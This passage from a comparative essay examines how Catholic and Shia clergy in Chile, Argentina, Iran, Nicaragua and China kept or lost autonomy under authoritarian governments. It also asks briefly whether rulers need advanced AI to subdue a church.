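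Falling Mass attendance is part of the explanation. The polling firm Social Weather Stations found that the share of Filipino Catholics who went to Mass every week fell from 64 per cent in 1991 to 38 per cent in December 2022. Rival religious groups also organise voters, and the Iglesia ni Cristo, a Philippine church whose members vote as a bloc, backed Ferdinand Marcos Jr. His campaign spread a flattering account of his father's rule online, where the clergy had no advantage like the one Radio Veritas gave them in 1983.

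The election result reflects the Church's ability to persuade voters, which is different from its ability to give people somewhere to gather. Jayeel Cornelio, who studies religion at a Jesuit university in Manila, told Gregorio that Catholics still listen to priests about their personal lives but are less willing to listen to them about politics. He also thinks nobody could replace Sin, who faced a regime whose reach only the Church could match. In 2022, Filipinos also had opposition parties, independent news sites and social media.

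The Church can still organise protests. Since September 2025, its social action agency, Caritas Philippines, and secular groups have held three marches against corruption in public works under Marcos Jr. Catholic World Report's *Church honors Cardinal Sin as Philippines marks 40th peaceful revolution anniversary* (2026) describes the third, on 25 February 2026, when thousands of people gathered at the shrine on EDSA for the anniversary of the elder Marcos's fall.

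## Chile, Argentina and Iran: what autonomy does not guarantee

Most Philippine bishops tolerated martial law for about ten years, although Marcos could neither appoint nor dismiss them. Most Argentine bishops stayed silent about a far deadlier military government, or supported it. Chile's bishops answered to the same pope as Argentina's, taught the same doctrine and faced a similar junta, yet their Church created one of the best-known human rights offices in Latin America. Iran's clergy were independent enough to oppose the Shah, and many did, but the clerics who led the revolution then set up an autocracy of their own.

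### The Vicariate of Solidarity

General Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile on 11 September 1973. The bishops gave him qualified support at first. But Cardinal Raúl Silva Henríquez, the archbishop of Santiago, soon joined other Christian and Jewish leaders in a Committee of Cooperation for Peace, which gave legal and financial help to people the government was persecuting. In November 1975 Pinochet wrote to the cardinal that Marxists were using the committee, and demanded that he dissolve it. The cardinal did so, but weeks later he resumed the work through the Vicariate of Solidarity, a department of his archdiocese.

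The historian María Soledad del Villar calls this a great move in the Associated Press' *The Catholic Church defended human rights during Chile’s dictatorship* (2023), because Pinochet had no power to close an institution of the Catholic Church. He had enough soldiers to close it by force. But he went to Mass every Sunday and later said that Our Lady of Mount Carmel had saved him from assassins, and a raid on the archdiocese would probably have cost him support among Catholics who otherwise liked him.

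People usually heard about the Vicariate from their parish priest. A social worker recorded each case and judged its urgency. If soldiers were threatening someone's life, she looked for a hiding place or a foreign visa. If they had already made an arrest, she passed the details to a lawyer, who prepared a court petition. The staff, which also included doctors and archivists, helped people of any religion or none, organised soup kitchens and labour exchanges, and sometimes went to the morgue to look for the missing.

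The lawyers' main tool was the *amparo*, Chile's version of habeas corpus, which lets anyone ask a court to produce a detained person. The International Commission of Jurists' *Chile time of reckoning* (1992) describes how the courts made it almost useless. The law gave an appeals court 24 hours to rule, but from March 1975 the Supreme Court told judges to send their questions to the Ministry of the Interior instead of to the secret police, the DINA, which usually held the prisoner. The ministry replied on a standard form. If the ministry gave the number of an arrest decree, the court ruled the detention lawful, and if it denied the arrest, the court ruled that there was no detention to end. A Vicariate lawyer, Héctor Contreras, said that the DINA used the weeks of waiting to decide whether the prisoner would live, and the ministry then sent whichever answer fitted.

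The Vicariate published a tally of 54 petitions from the first half of 1977. The courts settled none within 24 hours and only two within ten days, and 17 took more than a month. Between 1973 and 1978, Chilean courts rejected thousands of petitions, including many unconnected to the Vicariate, and accepted three or four.

Even winning in court did not guarantee a release. Carlos Contreras Maluje, a former local official, disappeared from a Santiago street in November 1976. Eyewitnesses and other evidence pointed to air force intelligence, and in January 1977 the appeals court ordered his release by two votes to one. Pinochet denied holding him, and a military court closed the case. In 1984 an air force defector, Andrés Valenzuela, told the Vicariate that he had taken part in the kidnapping and that the kidnappers had killed Contreras the same night.

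The petitions did produce a written record. Vicaría de la Solidaridad (2026), the foundation that keeps the archive, counts more than 85,000 legal documents, including petitions, trial papers and sworn statements. One case could generate dozens of these, so the figure is not a count of petitions. The Associated Press reports 47,000 recorded violations. In 1989 a military prosecutor came to demand the files, and Bishop Sergio Valech refused to hand them over. After Pinochet left office, a truth commission used them, and courts reopened many cases.

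It is harder to say whether the Vicariate checked Pinochet while he ruled. Disappearances became much rarer after 1977, when he dissolved the DINA, but the United States was also pressing him hard because the DINA had murdered an exiled opponent, Orlando Letelier, in Washington. The Vicariate's lawyers probably saved some prisoners by quickly making their detention known. The clearest sign that the security forces took the office seriously came in March 1985, when police officers kidnapped José Manuel Parada, a communist who ran its archive, and cut his throat. The resulting scandal forced the head of the police, who sat on the junta, to resign.

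### Argentina's bishops and the state's money

Argentina's armed forces took power in March 1976. An official commission later documented almost 9,000 disappearances, and human rights groups believe the true number was as high as 30,000. Only a handful of the country's more than 80 bishops openly denounced the junta. One of them, Enrique Angelelli of La Rioja, died in August 1976 in what the military called a car accident. In 2014, a court convicted two former officers of murdering him.

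The bishops jointly objected to torture and disappearances in a statement of May 1977, and some asked the generals privately about individual prisoners. But they created nothing like the Vicariate, and bishops often refused to see relatives of the disappeared. Adolfo Tortolo, who led the bishops' conference at the time of the coup, was also the chief military chaplain and supported the junta. The political scientist Anthony Gill titled the chapter on Argentina in his book *Rendering unto Caesar* "Complicity with the Devil".

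One obvious difference between the two churches was who paid the clergy. Chile separated church and state in its 1925 constitution. The government paid the archbishop of Santiago a fixed sum for five more years and then stopped. Argentina's constitution obliges the federal government to support Catholic worship. In 1979 the junta set a monthly payment for each serving bishop at 80 per cent of a federal judge's salary, and in 1980 it added payments for parish priests in border areas.

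This fits the idea that independent income protects a church, but the bishops had already been quiet for three years when the junta made its offer, so the money looks more like a reward than a bribe. The state had also supported worship long before 1976, and the law entitled the few bishops who criticized the junta to the same payment as its supporters. The Chilean Church also faced financial pressure. Its schools and universities received public money, and within weeks of the coup Pinochet had put an admiral in charge of the Catholic University in Santiago. The Vicariate depended largely on donations from churches abroad.

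State pay probably mattered most as part of the Church's wider relationship with the state. Argentine presidents had a say in choosing bishops until a 1966 agreement with the Vatican, so many of the bishops who led the Church in 1976 had been acceptable to some earlier government. They had autonomy by then, but they had made their careers when the Church had much less of it.

### Gill's explanation

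Gill argues that bishops opposed dictators where Protestants were taking the poor away from them. For centuries the Catholic Church in Latin America had almost no competitors. Its bishops could ally with whoever ruled and receive money and privileges in return, and poor Catholics who resented this had nowhere else to go. In the twentieth century Pentecostal preachers began to recruit in poor neighbourhoods. Bishops who were losing members then had to persuade the poor that the Church was on their side, and after its long alliance with the rich, kind words were not enough. Criticising a dictator was convincing because bishops risked losing their money and privileges by doing it.

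According to Bellin's review, Gill tested this with a statistical comparison across countries, brief histories of twelve of them, some interviews, and close studies of Chile and Argentina. Protestant competition was the best predictor of what the bishops did. The bishops of Chile and Brazil, where competition was strong, denounced military rule, while those of Argentina, Uruguay, Honduras and Bolivia did not. Poverty and repression explained little, since both were severe in Bolivia and Guatemala, where the bishops supported the government.

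Lotfy found that religious monopolies are less likely to object to autocratic practices, which gives the theory some support from outside Latin America. Gill has acknowledged that competition does not lead directly to human rights, writing in the Berkley Center's *Religious Liberty Benefits All Faiths in Latin America* that Catholics first tried to restrict Protestants' right to organise. Competition presumably pushes bishops towards the poor only when the state will not suppress their competitors for them.

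Many of Chile's Pentecostal leaders publicly endorsed Pinochet in 1974, and he rewarded them with official attention. A Catholic bishop who wanted to keep poor parishioners could therefore offer them something that the local Pentecostal pastor did not. But competition for members seems unlikely to explain the speed of the first response. Silva Henríquez was sheltering people within weeks of the coup, working with Protestant clergy, though they came from older churches such as the Lutherans.

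Gill rejects theology as an explanation because the reforms of the Second Vatican Council reached every Latin American church, but only some of those churches opposed dictators. This rules out official doctrine, but individual bishops' beliefs could still explain the difference. Many Argentine bishops disliked the council's reforms and thought they were defending a Catholic nation against Marxism, while Chilean bishops had been among the region's leading reformers since before the council. That contrast is enough for Philpott's theory, which requires only that church leaders differ in their political theology.

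His case against explanations based on leaders is weaker. He objects that they don't generalise and that they ignore the institutions that shape leaders' decisions. Both points are fair, but an explanation can be true of one country even if it doesn't apply to others. Without Silva Henríquez, there might have been no Vicariate. It still outlived his leadership. When he retired in 1983, the Vatican replaced him with a more conservative archbishop, Juan Francisco Fresno, who kept the office open and in 1985 brought opposition parties together behind a joint call for democracy. By then the Vicariate was so established that a cautious archbishop would have found it embarrassing to close.

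The bishops' ties to soldiers and politicians may explain as much about their response to military rule as Protestant competition does. Both Chile and Argentina had military chaplains, but in Argentina one man had led the chaplains and the bishops' conference at the same time. Chile's Church was close to the Christian Democrats, a large party that Pinochet banned, so some of the people he harassed were the bishops' friends. Argentina's largest party was Peronist, and in 1955 Peronist crowds had burned churches in Buenos Aires. Bishops who remembered the burnings had a reason to welcome the army, whether or not they faced competition from Pentecostals.

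Guatemala is a difficult case for Anthony Gill's theory of religious competition. The Christian Century's *Rendering Unto Caesar, by Anthony Gill, and Religious Politics in Latin America*, a review of his book, lists it with Brazil and Chile as a country where as many Protestants as Catholics may be in church on a given weekend, yet its bishops were among those who supported the government. Much of the Protestant growth there came in the late 1970s and 1980s, and the bishops later became more critical, so the timing may still fit the theory. *Latin American Catholicism in an Age of Religious and Political Pluralism*, a comparison of Argentina, Chile, Brazil and Mexico based on 620 bishops' documents issued since 2000, includes competition as one factor, along with the Church's capacity to mobilise civil society and the political leanings of Catholics themselves.

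Bellin worries most that the theory rests entirely on the Catholic Church, which is unusually centralised and was dominant in every country Gill studied. She also notes that a theory built to show that churches behave like firms cannot show when religious conviction matters. Competition probably pushes bishops towards the poor. But Argentina and Chile differed in competition, state pay, party politics and the views of their bishops, so comparing the two cannot show which difference was decisive.

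### Iran's clergy before the revolution

Bellin wonders whether clergy in a less centralised religion, such as Islam, would be more answerable to their followers. Iran's Shia clergy are close to a test case. Believers owe a religious tax called *khums*, a fifth of certain kinds of income. By custom they choose a senior cleric, or *marja*, and pay the tax to him, so a marja who loses his followers' respect also loses their money. He uses the money to pay seminary students, maintain mosques and help the poor.

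Much of the clergy's money came from the bazaar, the merchants and craftsmen who still handled a large part of Iran's trade. Keddie's *Iranian Revolutions in Comparative Perspective* observes that the bazaar had survived largely intact, unlike its counterparts in Egypt and Turkey, and that wealthy merchants were important in every Iranian revolution. In the 1970s Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi's government gave the bazaar more reason to fund opposition by blaming shopkeepers for inflation and jailing thousands of them. The shah had also taken over religious endowments and trained a corps of state preachers, but he could not easily tax or stop private gifts from merchants to ayatollahs.

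The clergy also had mosques in every town and most villages. Estimates run as high as 40,000 mosques, though nobody had a reliable count. People could gather in them with little risk, hear news that the newspapers did not print, and pass on instructions. The Shah had banned the secular parties or left them powerless, so the opposition had no other network of that size.

Shia Islam has no single head like the pope, but some of its most senior clerics lived in Najaf, Iraq, where the Shah could not arrest them. Ruhollah Khomeini was among them. The Shah had expelled him in 1964 for denouncing the government, and for most of the next fourteen years he taught in Najaf while followers smuggled cassettes of his sermons into Iran. In October 1978 Iraq forced him out at the Shah's request. He moved to a village near Paris, where access to foreign reporters and international telephone lines made him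 more influential.

Khomeini did not speak for all the clergy. The most widely followed ayatollah in Najaf, Abol-Qasem Khoei, avoided politics, and in the Iranian seminary city of Qom, Mohammad Kazem Shariatmadari wanted the Shah to respect the existing constitution. Khomeini's position was much more radical. In lectures in 1970, he had argued for government by a senior Islamic jurist. MERIP's *An Islamic State* (1988) calls this doctrine a major departure from earlier Islamic political thought and practice, including Shia practice. Many of the students, liberals and shopkeepers who marched under his portrait in 1978 had never read the lectures.

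### The forty-day cycle

On 7 January 1978 the newspaper *Ettela'at*, at the Shah's instigation, published an article that insulted Khomeini. Over the next two days seminary students in Qom protested, merchants closed their shops in support, and five people died in clashes with the police. *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) describes how mourning for the dead led to further unrest. Shia families hold a memorial on the fortieth day after a death, so on 18 February people in several cities gathered to mourn the dead of Qom. Some of those gatherings turned into riots, and more people died. Mourners gathered for them at the end of March, and deaths at those memorials led to more gatherings in May.

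Like the Monday prayers in Leipzig, the memorials had dates that everyone knew in advance. The forty days between a death and its memorial also gave organisers time to spread the news to other cities. But unlike the Leipzig prayers, each round of memorials depended on new deaths. The cycle wound down in June, as many participants grew wary of violence and leading activists became more cautious. If the Shah's police had been able to control a memorial without shooting anyone, they might have ended the cycle much sooner.

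Islamist activists revived the protests during the fasting month of Ramadan, which began on 5 August. On 19 August a fire at the Cinema Rex in the oil city of Abadan killed more than 400 people. Most Iranians blamed the Shah, though Jafari says the evidence points to Islamist extremists. On 8 September soldiers fired into a crowd in Tehran and killed 79 people. The demonstrations became smaller after that, and on 28 September the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that the Shah would stay in power for another ten years.

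### Oil and the people who pumped it

The Shah's fall puzzled scholars of revolution. In *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution* (first published in 1982), Skocpol (1994) compares it with the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. She had argued that revolutions happen when a state breaks down, usually under foreign military pressure, and that revolutionaries don't deliberately cause them. But the Shah had not lost a war, he had more than 300,000 soldiers and police, and a movement that set out to overthrow him succeeded.

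Part of her answer is that Iran under the Shah was a rentier state, one that lives on income from abroad, in this case from oil, and so does not have to tax its own people heavily. A king who needs taxes must bargain with landowners or merchants, who then become allies with something to lose if he falls. The Shah needed little from Iranians and dealt with them mainly by spending money on them. He subsidised food and built factories, and he also bought weapons. When prices rose and oil income stopped growing, no independent class had a strong reason to defend him.

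Skocpol also describes the opposition that could exploit this weakness. It was based in "urban communal enclaves", the bazaar districts where merchants, craftsmen and clergy had their own money and had known each other for years. In passages quoted by Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, she argues that no propaganda invented mid-crisis could have replaced these ties. Shia stories about martyrdom at the hands of an unjust ruler helped people to keep marching after soldiers had shot at them. *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014) points out that this account, unlike her earlier theory, makes ideas a cause in their own right, and that it leaves much less hope of a general law of revolutions.

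Oil revenue freed the Shah from relying on taxpayers but left him dependent on oil workers, a weakness that automated wells would have removed. *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution* (2021) gives 30,000 oil workers in 1977. Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* puts them at 2.3 per cent of 3.54 million workers, or about 81,000, and roughly twice that if subcontractors' employees are included. By either estimate, a small part of the workforce produced five to six million barrels a day and most of the government's income.

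Oil workers first struck at the Tehran refinery on 8 September 1978 and returned to work after officials made concessions. A second wave of strikes began with a sit-in at the Abadan refinery on 16 October. By then the strikers wanted an end to martial law, the release of political prisoners, and the replacement of foreign staff with Iranians. They formed strike committees during October and November. When they stopped work again in early December, they demanded that the Shah leave. Soldiers forced some of them to work at bayonet point. Officials threatened to dismiss strikers, and more than 6,000 quit.

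In early January *Ettela'at* reported that the country needed about 960,000 barrels of oil a day for its own use, almost four times what it was producing, which meant output had fallen to around a twentieth of normal. Ministries and the army ran short of fuel. People also learned about the strikes from the shortages, because they could see the queues at petrol stations even when censors kept demonstrations out of the newspapers.

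The clergy did not organise the first strikes. Many of the strike leaders were leftists or sympathised with the left, and in Ahwaz, in the southern oilfields, Marxists made up 35 per cent of the delegates to the strike committee. Khomeini's call for a general strike on 2 December helped restart the strikes, but his most important move was to appoint a committee on 29 December under Mehdi Bazargan, a religious liberal. Its task was to persuade some strikers to produce enough fuel for Iranian homes while keeping up the pressure on the government. The strikers had no national organisation that could take the committee's place, and by late January it was running almost the whole oil industry and even issuing export permits.

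A religious leader was now carrying out one of the state's main functions while the Shah's government was still in office. Jafari argues in *Centrality of class independence* that this control of oil gave the Council of the Islamic Revolution its authority. Khomeini had set up the council on 12 January 1979 to prepare a new government. The Shah left the country four days later, and an uprising on 10 and 11 February brought down what remained of his regime. Jafari wrote for a socialist newspaper and wishes the workers had kept control, but his point that the outcome was open holds up well. In *Fluid History* (2018), he argues that Khomeini could decide the revolution's outcome because he had taken over the strikes.

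### Clerics under a clerical state

The new rulers spent their first three years removing their allies. Bazargan, the prime minister, resigned in November 1979 after students seized the American embassy and Khomeini backed them. Arjomand, a historian of Shia Islam, calls the events of that month a clerical coup d'état. The government dissolved the oil workers' councils after they clashed with their new managers. By late 1981, according to Jafari's thesis, Khomeini's followers had repressed every rival group that had helped overthrow the Shah. Halliday, in *The Iranian Revolution and Its Implications*, wrote that Islamic dictatorship had replaced the Shah's centralism, and described Khomeini's version of Islam as recently put together and alien to the Iranian people.

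Iran's clergy helped to remove the Shah, and the constitution of 1979 then gave a cleric powers arguably greater than the Shah's. This is roughly what Philpott would expect of religious leaders who have independence but no democratic political theology.

Autonomy then became a problem for the ruling clerics. Believers could still choose which marja to follow and pay their religious taxes to, and he might not support the government. The state responded mostly with money and appointments. Khomeini put his own representative in charge of the shrine at Mashhad, one of the country's richest religious endowments. New foundations under clerical control took over the Shah's property and the businesses of people who had fled. Public funding for seminaries grew. The leader's office became a major payer of students' stipends and chose the Friday preachers in the main cities. Young clerics could still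 live on private donations, but they had better career prospects if they accepted state support.

A clerical court outside the ordinary judiciary, answerable to the leader, dealt with many dissenting clerics. Even the highest rank, that of marja, gave little protection. Shariatmadari opposed rule by a single jurist, and in December 1979 his supporters briefly took over much of Tabriz. In 1982 the government accused him of knowing about a plot to kill Khomeini. An association of seminary teachers declared that he was no longer a marja. This had no real precedent, because believers had always decided for themselves whom to follow. He died under house arrest in 1986.

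Hossein-Ali Montazeri had helped write the doctrine of clerical rule into the constitution, and he was Khomeini's chosen successor. He lost that position in March 1989 after protesting the execution of thousands of political prisoners in 1988. This left no marja of his standing who was acceptable to the government. In April Khomeini ordered a revision of the constitution so that the leader would no longer have to be a marja. Khomeini died in June, before the revision was complete, and a middle-ranking cleric, Ali Khamenei, succeeded him. Voters approved the new rule in a referendum in July.

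Montazeri spent more than five years under house arrest and kept criticising the government until his death in December 2009, during mass protests over a disputed presidential election. Huge crowds came to his funeral in Qom and chanted against Khamenei. The ceremonies for the seventh day after his death fell on Ashura, when Shias mourn the martyrdom of Husayn, the Prophet's grandson, and protesters filled the streets of Tehran. At least eight people died. Duck of Minerva had noted in June that the security forces were reportedly full of loyalists and showed no open split, and they did not split in December either.

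## Nicaragua since 2018: autonomy removed by ordinary means

Iran's rulers brought independent clerics under control mainly through money and appointments. Daniel Ortega, who returned to Nicaragua's presidency in 2007, had no comparable say over who became a Catholic bishop. When the bishops sheltered his opponents in 2018 and then asked him to hold an early election, he began depriving the Church of its money, its leaders and its public gatherings. He used police, judges, border guards and bank freezes, none of which required advanced AI.

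### The bishops and the 2018 protests

Ortega's first government fought the bishops through most of the 1980s, but he later courted them. Cardinal Miguel Obando, once his fiercest clerical critic, married him and Rosario Murillo in church in 2005. In 2006 Ortega's party voted for a total ban on abortion. Aleteia's *The bishops of Nicaragua, a country where Catholics suffer greatly, visit Rome* (2026) calls Obando's support decisive in Ortega's election victory that year. The alliance ended in April 2018, when protests against a social security reform grew into a revolt against the government.

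The fullest account of what followed is *Violaciones y abusos de los derechos humanos contra miembros de la Iglesia* (2024), by the UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua. The experts interviewed 63 people, but the government ignored their letters and refused to cooperate, so the report's findings rest on interviews with victims and exiles and on published sources. The experts applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would.

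Churches took in protesters who were wounded or running from the police, and treated them despite official instructions to deny them medical care. On 13 July about 200 people, mostly students, fled a university in Managua for the nearby Church of Divine Mercy. Police fired on the church with heavy weapons, including machine guns, and two students died of gunshot wounds to the head.

The bishops were also mediating, at the government's request. Talks opened on 16 May, but the bishops suspended them a week later because the government wanted to start with lifting the protesters' roadblocks and the opposition with democratic reforms. On 7 June the bishops gave Ortega their own proposal for constitutional reform and a presidential election in 2019, two years early.

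Ortega answered in a speech on 19 July that mediators should listen to both sides rather than take one, that the bishops had wanted a coup, and that churches had served as barracks for storing weapons and launching attacks. His complaint about mediation has some merit, since an early election was much closer to the opposition's position than to his, but proposing an election isn't a coup. When talks resumed in 2019, the bishops declined to take part, and the papal envoy, or nuncio, attended as a witness instead.

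### Money and property

For the next three years the Church suffered threats, vandalism and sieges of individual parishes, but it could still criticise the government. In October 2021 the bishops said that the coming election lacked basic guarantees. The government began taking systematic measures against the Church in 2022.

In May 2023 the government reportedly froze the bank accounts of every Catholic diocese and of some parishes and priests under its law against money laundering (UN, *Report of the Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua*, 2024). Nicaraguan officials could stop a diocese's payments through its bank, whereas Polish officials had spent decades chasing cash from the Sunday collection. Cash collections presumably continued in Nicaragua, but a diocese would struggle to pay a seminary's staff or receive a donation from Germany in cash.

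The government's other main tool was cancelling an organisation's legal personality, without which it cannot own property. The human rights group Nicaragua Nunca Más counted at least 342 organisations linked to Catholic or Protestant churches that lost their legal personality and property in 2023. They included the national branch of the charity Caritas, the Franciscans and the Jesuits. That December a court sentenced several former employees of Caritas in the diocese of Estelí to six years in prison for money laundering, which must have made other people reluctant to handle church funds.

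The government closed at least nine church universities in 2022 and 2023, usually saying that they had broken university regulations. It made a more serious charge against the Jesuits' Universidad Centroamericana, where students had organised and taken refuge in 2018. In August 2023 a judge ruled that the university had been operating as a centre of terrorism and ordered its buildings and accounts confiscated. More than 5,000 students had to stop their courses. A state university opened with the confiscated assets in December, but it refused to enrol many of these students because they had attended the Centroamericana.

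Martha Patricia Molina, an exiled lawyer who keeps the most widely cited count of attacks on the Church, recorded 43 church properties confiscated from 2018 to the end of 2025. The newspaper Confidencial counted 39 between 2022 and 2025, according to ACI Prensa's *¿Qué le espera a la Iglesia Católica en Nicaragua este 2026?* (2026). The two totals are close enough to be credible.

Nicaragua's government closed media outlets by administrative order, whereas Marcos's troops had to destroy a transmitter to silence Radio Veritas. In early August 2022 the telecommunications regulator, which answers to the presidency, ordered 12 outlets in the dioceses of Matagalpa and Estelí to close, and the authorities took their equipment. Radio María, a Catholic station, lasted until July 2024. The Tico Times (2024) reports that the government then cancelled its legal status and seized its property because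 the station had failed to declare where its income came from.

### Bishops, priests and Rome

Ortega's government first tried to use the Church's hierarchy against one of its bishops. In 2018 officials made public employees sign a letter that accused Silvio Báez, an auxiliary bishop of Managua, of stirring up violence and asked Pope Francis to transfer him. Báez left for Rome in April 2019 after receiving death threats.

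The government expelled the nuncio, Waldemar Sommertag, in March 2022. Catholic News Agency's *UN human rights report on Nicaragua cites attacks on Catholic Church* notes that he had supported dialogue at the start of the crisis. In February 2023, after Pope Francis expressed concern about Nicaragua, Ortega called the Church's leadership a mafia. A month later Francis compared Ortega's government to the communist and Nazi dictatorships, and Nicaragua suspended relations with the Holy See.

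The bishop of Matagalpa, Rolando Álvarez, was the most outspoken critic still in the country. Police detained him on 19 August 2022 and kept him under house arrest. On 9 February 2023 the government put 222 political prisoners on a plane to the United States, but Álvarez refused to go. The next day a court sentenced him to more than 26 years in prison for treason, undermining national integrity and spreading false news. The state also took away his nationality. The authorities put him in a punishment cell in La Modelo prison, and for 43 days his family heard nothing about his conditions. On 13 January 2024 the government expelled him to the Vatican with 18 other clerics.

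For a ruler, expelling a bishop has an advantage over imprisoning him. Cardinal Wyszyński was detained in Poland, so he was still there when Gomułka needed him in 1956, and he returned with more influence. A bishop in Rome or Miami can speak freely, but he cannot visit his parishes and is less likely to become a martyr. By agreeing to receive prisoners, the Vatican spared them years in a cell but also made it easier for Ortega to get rid of them. The government sent 31 priests and seminarians to the Vatican after two waves of arrests, in October 2023 and the following winter. Some were expelled within days of their arrest, without charge.

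By then, even a minor provocation could lead to expulsion. On 10 November 2024 Carlos Herrera, the bishop of Jinotega and president of the bishops' conference, complained during Mass that the mayor's noisy public events outside the cathedral were sacrilege. Vatican News' *Předseda nikaragujské biskupské konference vyhoštěn do exilu v Guatemale* (2024) reports that the authorities deported him to Guatemala three days later. He joined Báez, Álvarez and Isidoro Mora of Siuna in exile, which left five of Nicaragua's nine serving bishops in the country. Molina counts 304 priests and nuns who no longer work in Nicaragua.

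The absence of a bishop also limits the supply of priests, since only a bishop can ordain them. Church sources complain of restrictions on ordinations in the four dioceses whose bishops or administrators are abroad, according to Infobae's *La Santa Sede posterga hasta 2027 la visita de los obispos nicaragüenses* (2026). The same article says the Holy See postponed until 2027 a visit to Rome that all the bishops were due to make in October 2026, mainly for fear that the government would not let the five bishops still in Nicaragua return. The pope keeps his formal authority over Nicaragua's bishops, but he cannot safely call them to Rome.

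On 10 November 2026 the bishops still in the country elected Jorge Solórzano of Granada to replace Herrera as president of their conference. Infobae's *Con un tercio de sus obispos forzados al exilio, el episcopado nicaragüense* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV had received Herrera less than a month earlier and, according to the Nicaraguan newspaper La Prensa, recognised him as president. Herrera said nobody had consulted him. Rafael Aragón, an exiled Dominican, sees pressure from Murillo, who now governs as co-president with her husband. The conference, which is under heavy restrictions, may also have needed a president who was there to run it, and no public evidence settles why the bishops replaced him.

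### Processions and sermons

Before Holy Week in 2022, police officers went from parish to parish and told priests that they could not hold processions. That September, hundreds of officers surrounded a single church in Masaya to stop the feast of St Jerome, the country's longest religious festival. The government justifies such bans by saying that people could use religious events to create disorder, according to Infobae's *El Vaticano busca mecanismos para abrir un diálogo con el régimen* (2026).

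Independent researchers counted at least 3,176 banned processions in Holy Week 2023 and 4,800 a year later. Molina's running total was 18,808 at the end of 2025 and had passed 28,000 by November 2026, according to Infobae's *Cristofascismo en Nicaragua* (2026). Molina's list of reported bans up to August 2023 has only 64 entries, so the large totals evidently count every procession that a general order prevented. They are therefore a better measure of how much public worship has disappeared than of how often the police had to act.

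The authorities sent people to monitor indoor worship. One priest told the UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua that four uniformed policemen attended his Mass while a town hall official openly filmed him. Officials let priests know which subjects to avoid, including Álvarez's imprisonment. Police also inspect priests' phones and demand weekly reports of their activities. In August 2023 a court sentenced the journalist Víctor Ticay to eight years in prison after he broadcast a procession.

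The government has since extended its restrictions to home visits. In January 2026 it told the diocese of León, where altar boys had been going door to door, to stop visiting lay people at home and to keep all its activities inside church buildings, according to Crux's *Nicaraguan regime forbids door-to-door pastoral visits in Diocese of León* (2026).

Protestant churches that had not criticised Ortega faced some of the same treatment. Police cancelled a rural congregation's Christmas party for about 20 children in 2022. Another congregation, which used to meet three times a week, could hold only one 45-minute meeting on Sundays, and its pastor said many members had stopped coming out of fear. The UN experts concluded from cases like these that the government's motive was political rather than religious. The government objected to anyone who could bring people together without its permission.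 That motive better explains the treatment of the altar boys and the cancelled Christmas party than the charge of plotting a coup does.

### What remained by November 2026

Priests still say Mass, and the pope still appoints bishops. The government wants control over those appointments, which implies that Ortega doesn't have it yet. *In Leo's diplomatic approach to Nicaragua, timing will be key* (Beltrán, 2025) suggests that this demand may limit what Pope Leo can do. Molina told Crux that the dictatorship "does not fully control the Church" and that only a few bishops and priests collaborate with it.

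Of the three parts of autonomy, the Church has kept a weakened power to choose its leaders. It can spend money only as far as officials allow, and it can hardly speak in public. It can no longer shelter anyone or call a crowd into the street. Even foreign bishops have become careful. On 25 November 2026 the Central American bishops' secretariat published a letter that supported Nicaragua's exiled priests and called for religious freedom but did not name the government (Infobae, *El episcopado de Centroamérica pide acoger y apoyar a los sacerdotes nicaragüenses*, 2026). The exiles can speak, but a UN report in March found that the government runs a surveillance network against Nicaraguans abroad (UN News, 2026).

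The effect on believers is the hardest to judge. In 2020, 51 per cent of Nicaraguans told the pollster Latinobarómetro that they had a lot of trust in the Catholic Church, more than twice the share who said so of the government. In December 2022 Latinobarómetro announced that it would not survey the country again while its interviewers risked arrest by the authorities. Believers may be as committed as before, but they have lost most of the occasions when they could see how many of them there were.

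The government occasionally permits processions. In late 2026 it allowed a parish in Managua to hold one at six o'clock on each of the nine days before a Marian feast. Aragón called this a safety valve. Allowing a few processions after banning thousands also makes the ruler seem in control.

### Whether this needed AI

A ruler therefore does not need advanced AI to break a church's autonomy. A Polish security officer in 1953 would have recognized most of Ortega's methods. Much the same methods failed in Poland, so better technology is unlikely to be the main reason Ortega succeeded.

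Other differences seem more important. Nicaragua's clergy is far smaller than Poland's was, and by 2020 about 41 per cent of Nicaraguans belonged to other Christian churches, so the bishops could not claim to speak for nearly everyone. Ortega had also crushed the protests by force before he moved against the Church as a whole, and he faced no strike or mutiny that gave him a reason to bargain. A church's money, hierarchy and members make attacking it riskier, but a ruler who has little to fear from the people it can mobilise may attack it anyway.

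One small country can't show how often conventional repression would be enough. Repression in Nicaragua also took many people to monitor sermons, surround the church in Masaya and sign court orders. The government did not entirely trust these people. It has dismissed more than a tenth of the judiciary's staff since 2018, and civil servants need its permission to travel abroad. Ortega found enough willing officials to subdue the Church in a country of about seven million people, but a ruler with a hundred million believers to watch might not. AI might reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust with such work, and China already combines financial charges against religious leaders with digital monitoring.

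## China: religious bodies under digital surveillance

China's government has far more police, cameras and payment records than Nicaragua's, and it has had decades to build official religious organisations that it controls. Its treatment of Christians is probably the closest evidence of how digital tools affect a religious body's autonomy. But the government also relies heavily on confiscated passports, fraud trials and neighbours who report each other, and digital tools explain less of its success than one might expect.

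### Official churches, unregistered churches and Sinicization

The state recognises five religions: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. It lets Catholics worship only in churches under the Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association, and it expects Protestant congregations to join a similar body, the Three-Self Patriotic Movement. Officials control appointments, finances and seminary applications. In 2018 the Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which handles the party's relations with groups outside it, absorbed the government agency responsible for religion.

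Many Christians refuse to join a state church because they believe it would make them put the party above God, according to VOA's *Christian Group, Family Decry Detention of Another 'House Church' Elder in China*. The Protestants among them meet in "house churches", which range from a few families in a flat to networks of thousands, and the Catholics belong to an underground church loyal to Rome. Human Rights Watch (2026) estimates that China has 12 million Catholics in all. Fakti's *China Steps Up Major Crackdown on Christians* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of more than 44 million Christians in state-approved churches. Nobody has a reliable count of unregistered Christians, though most guesses are in the tens of millions.

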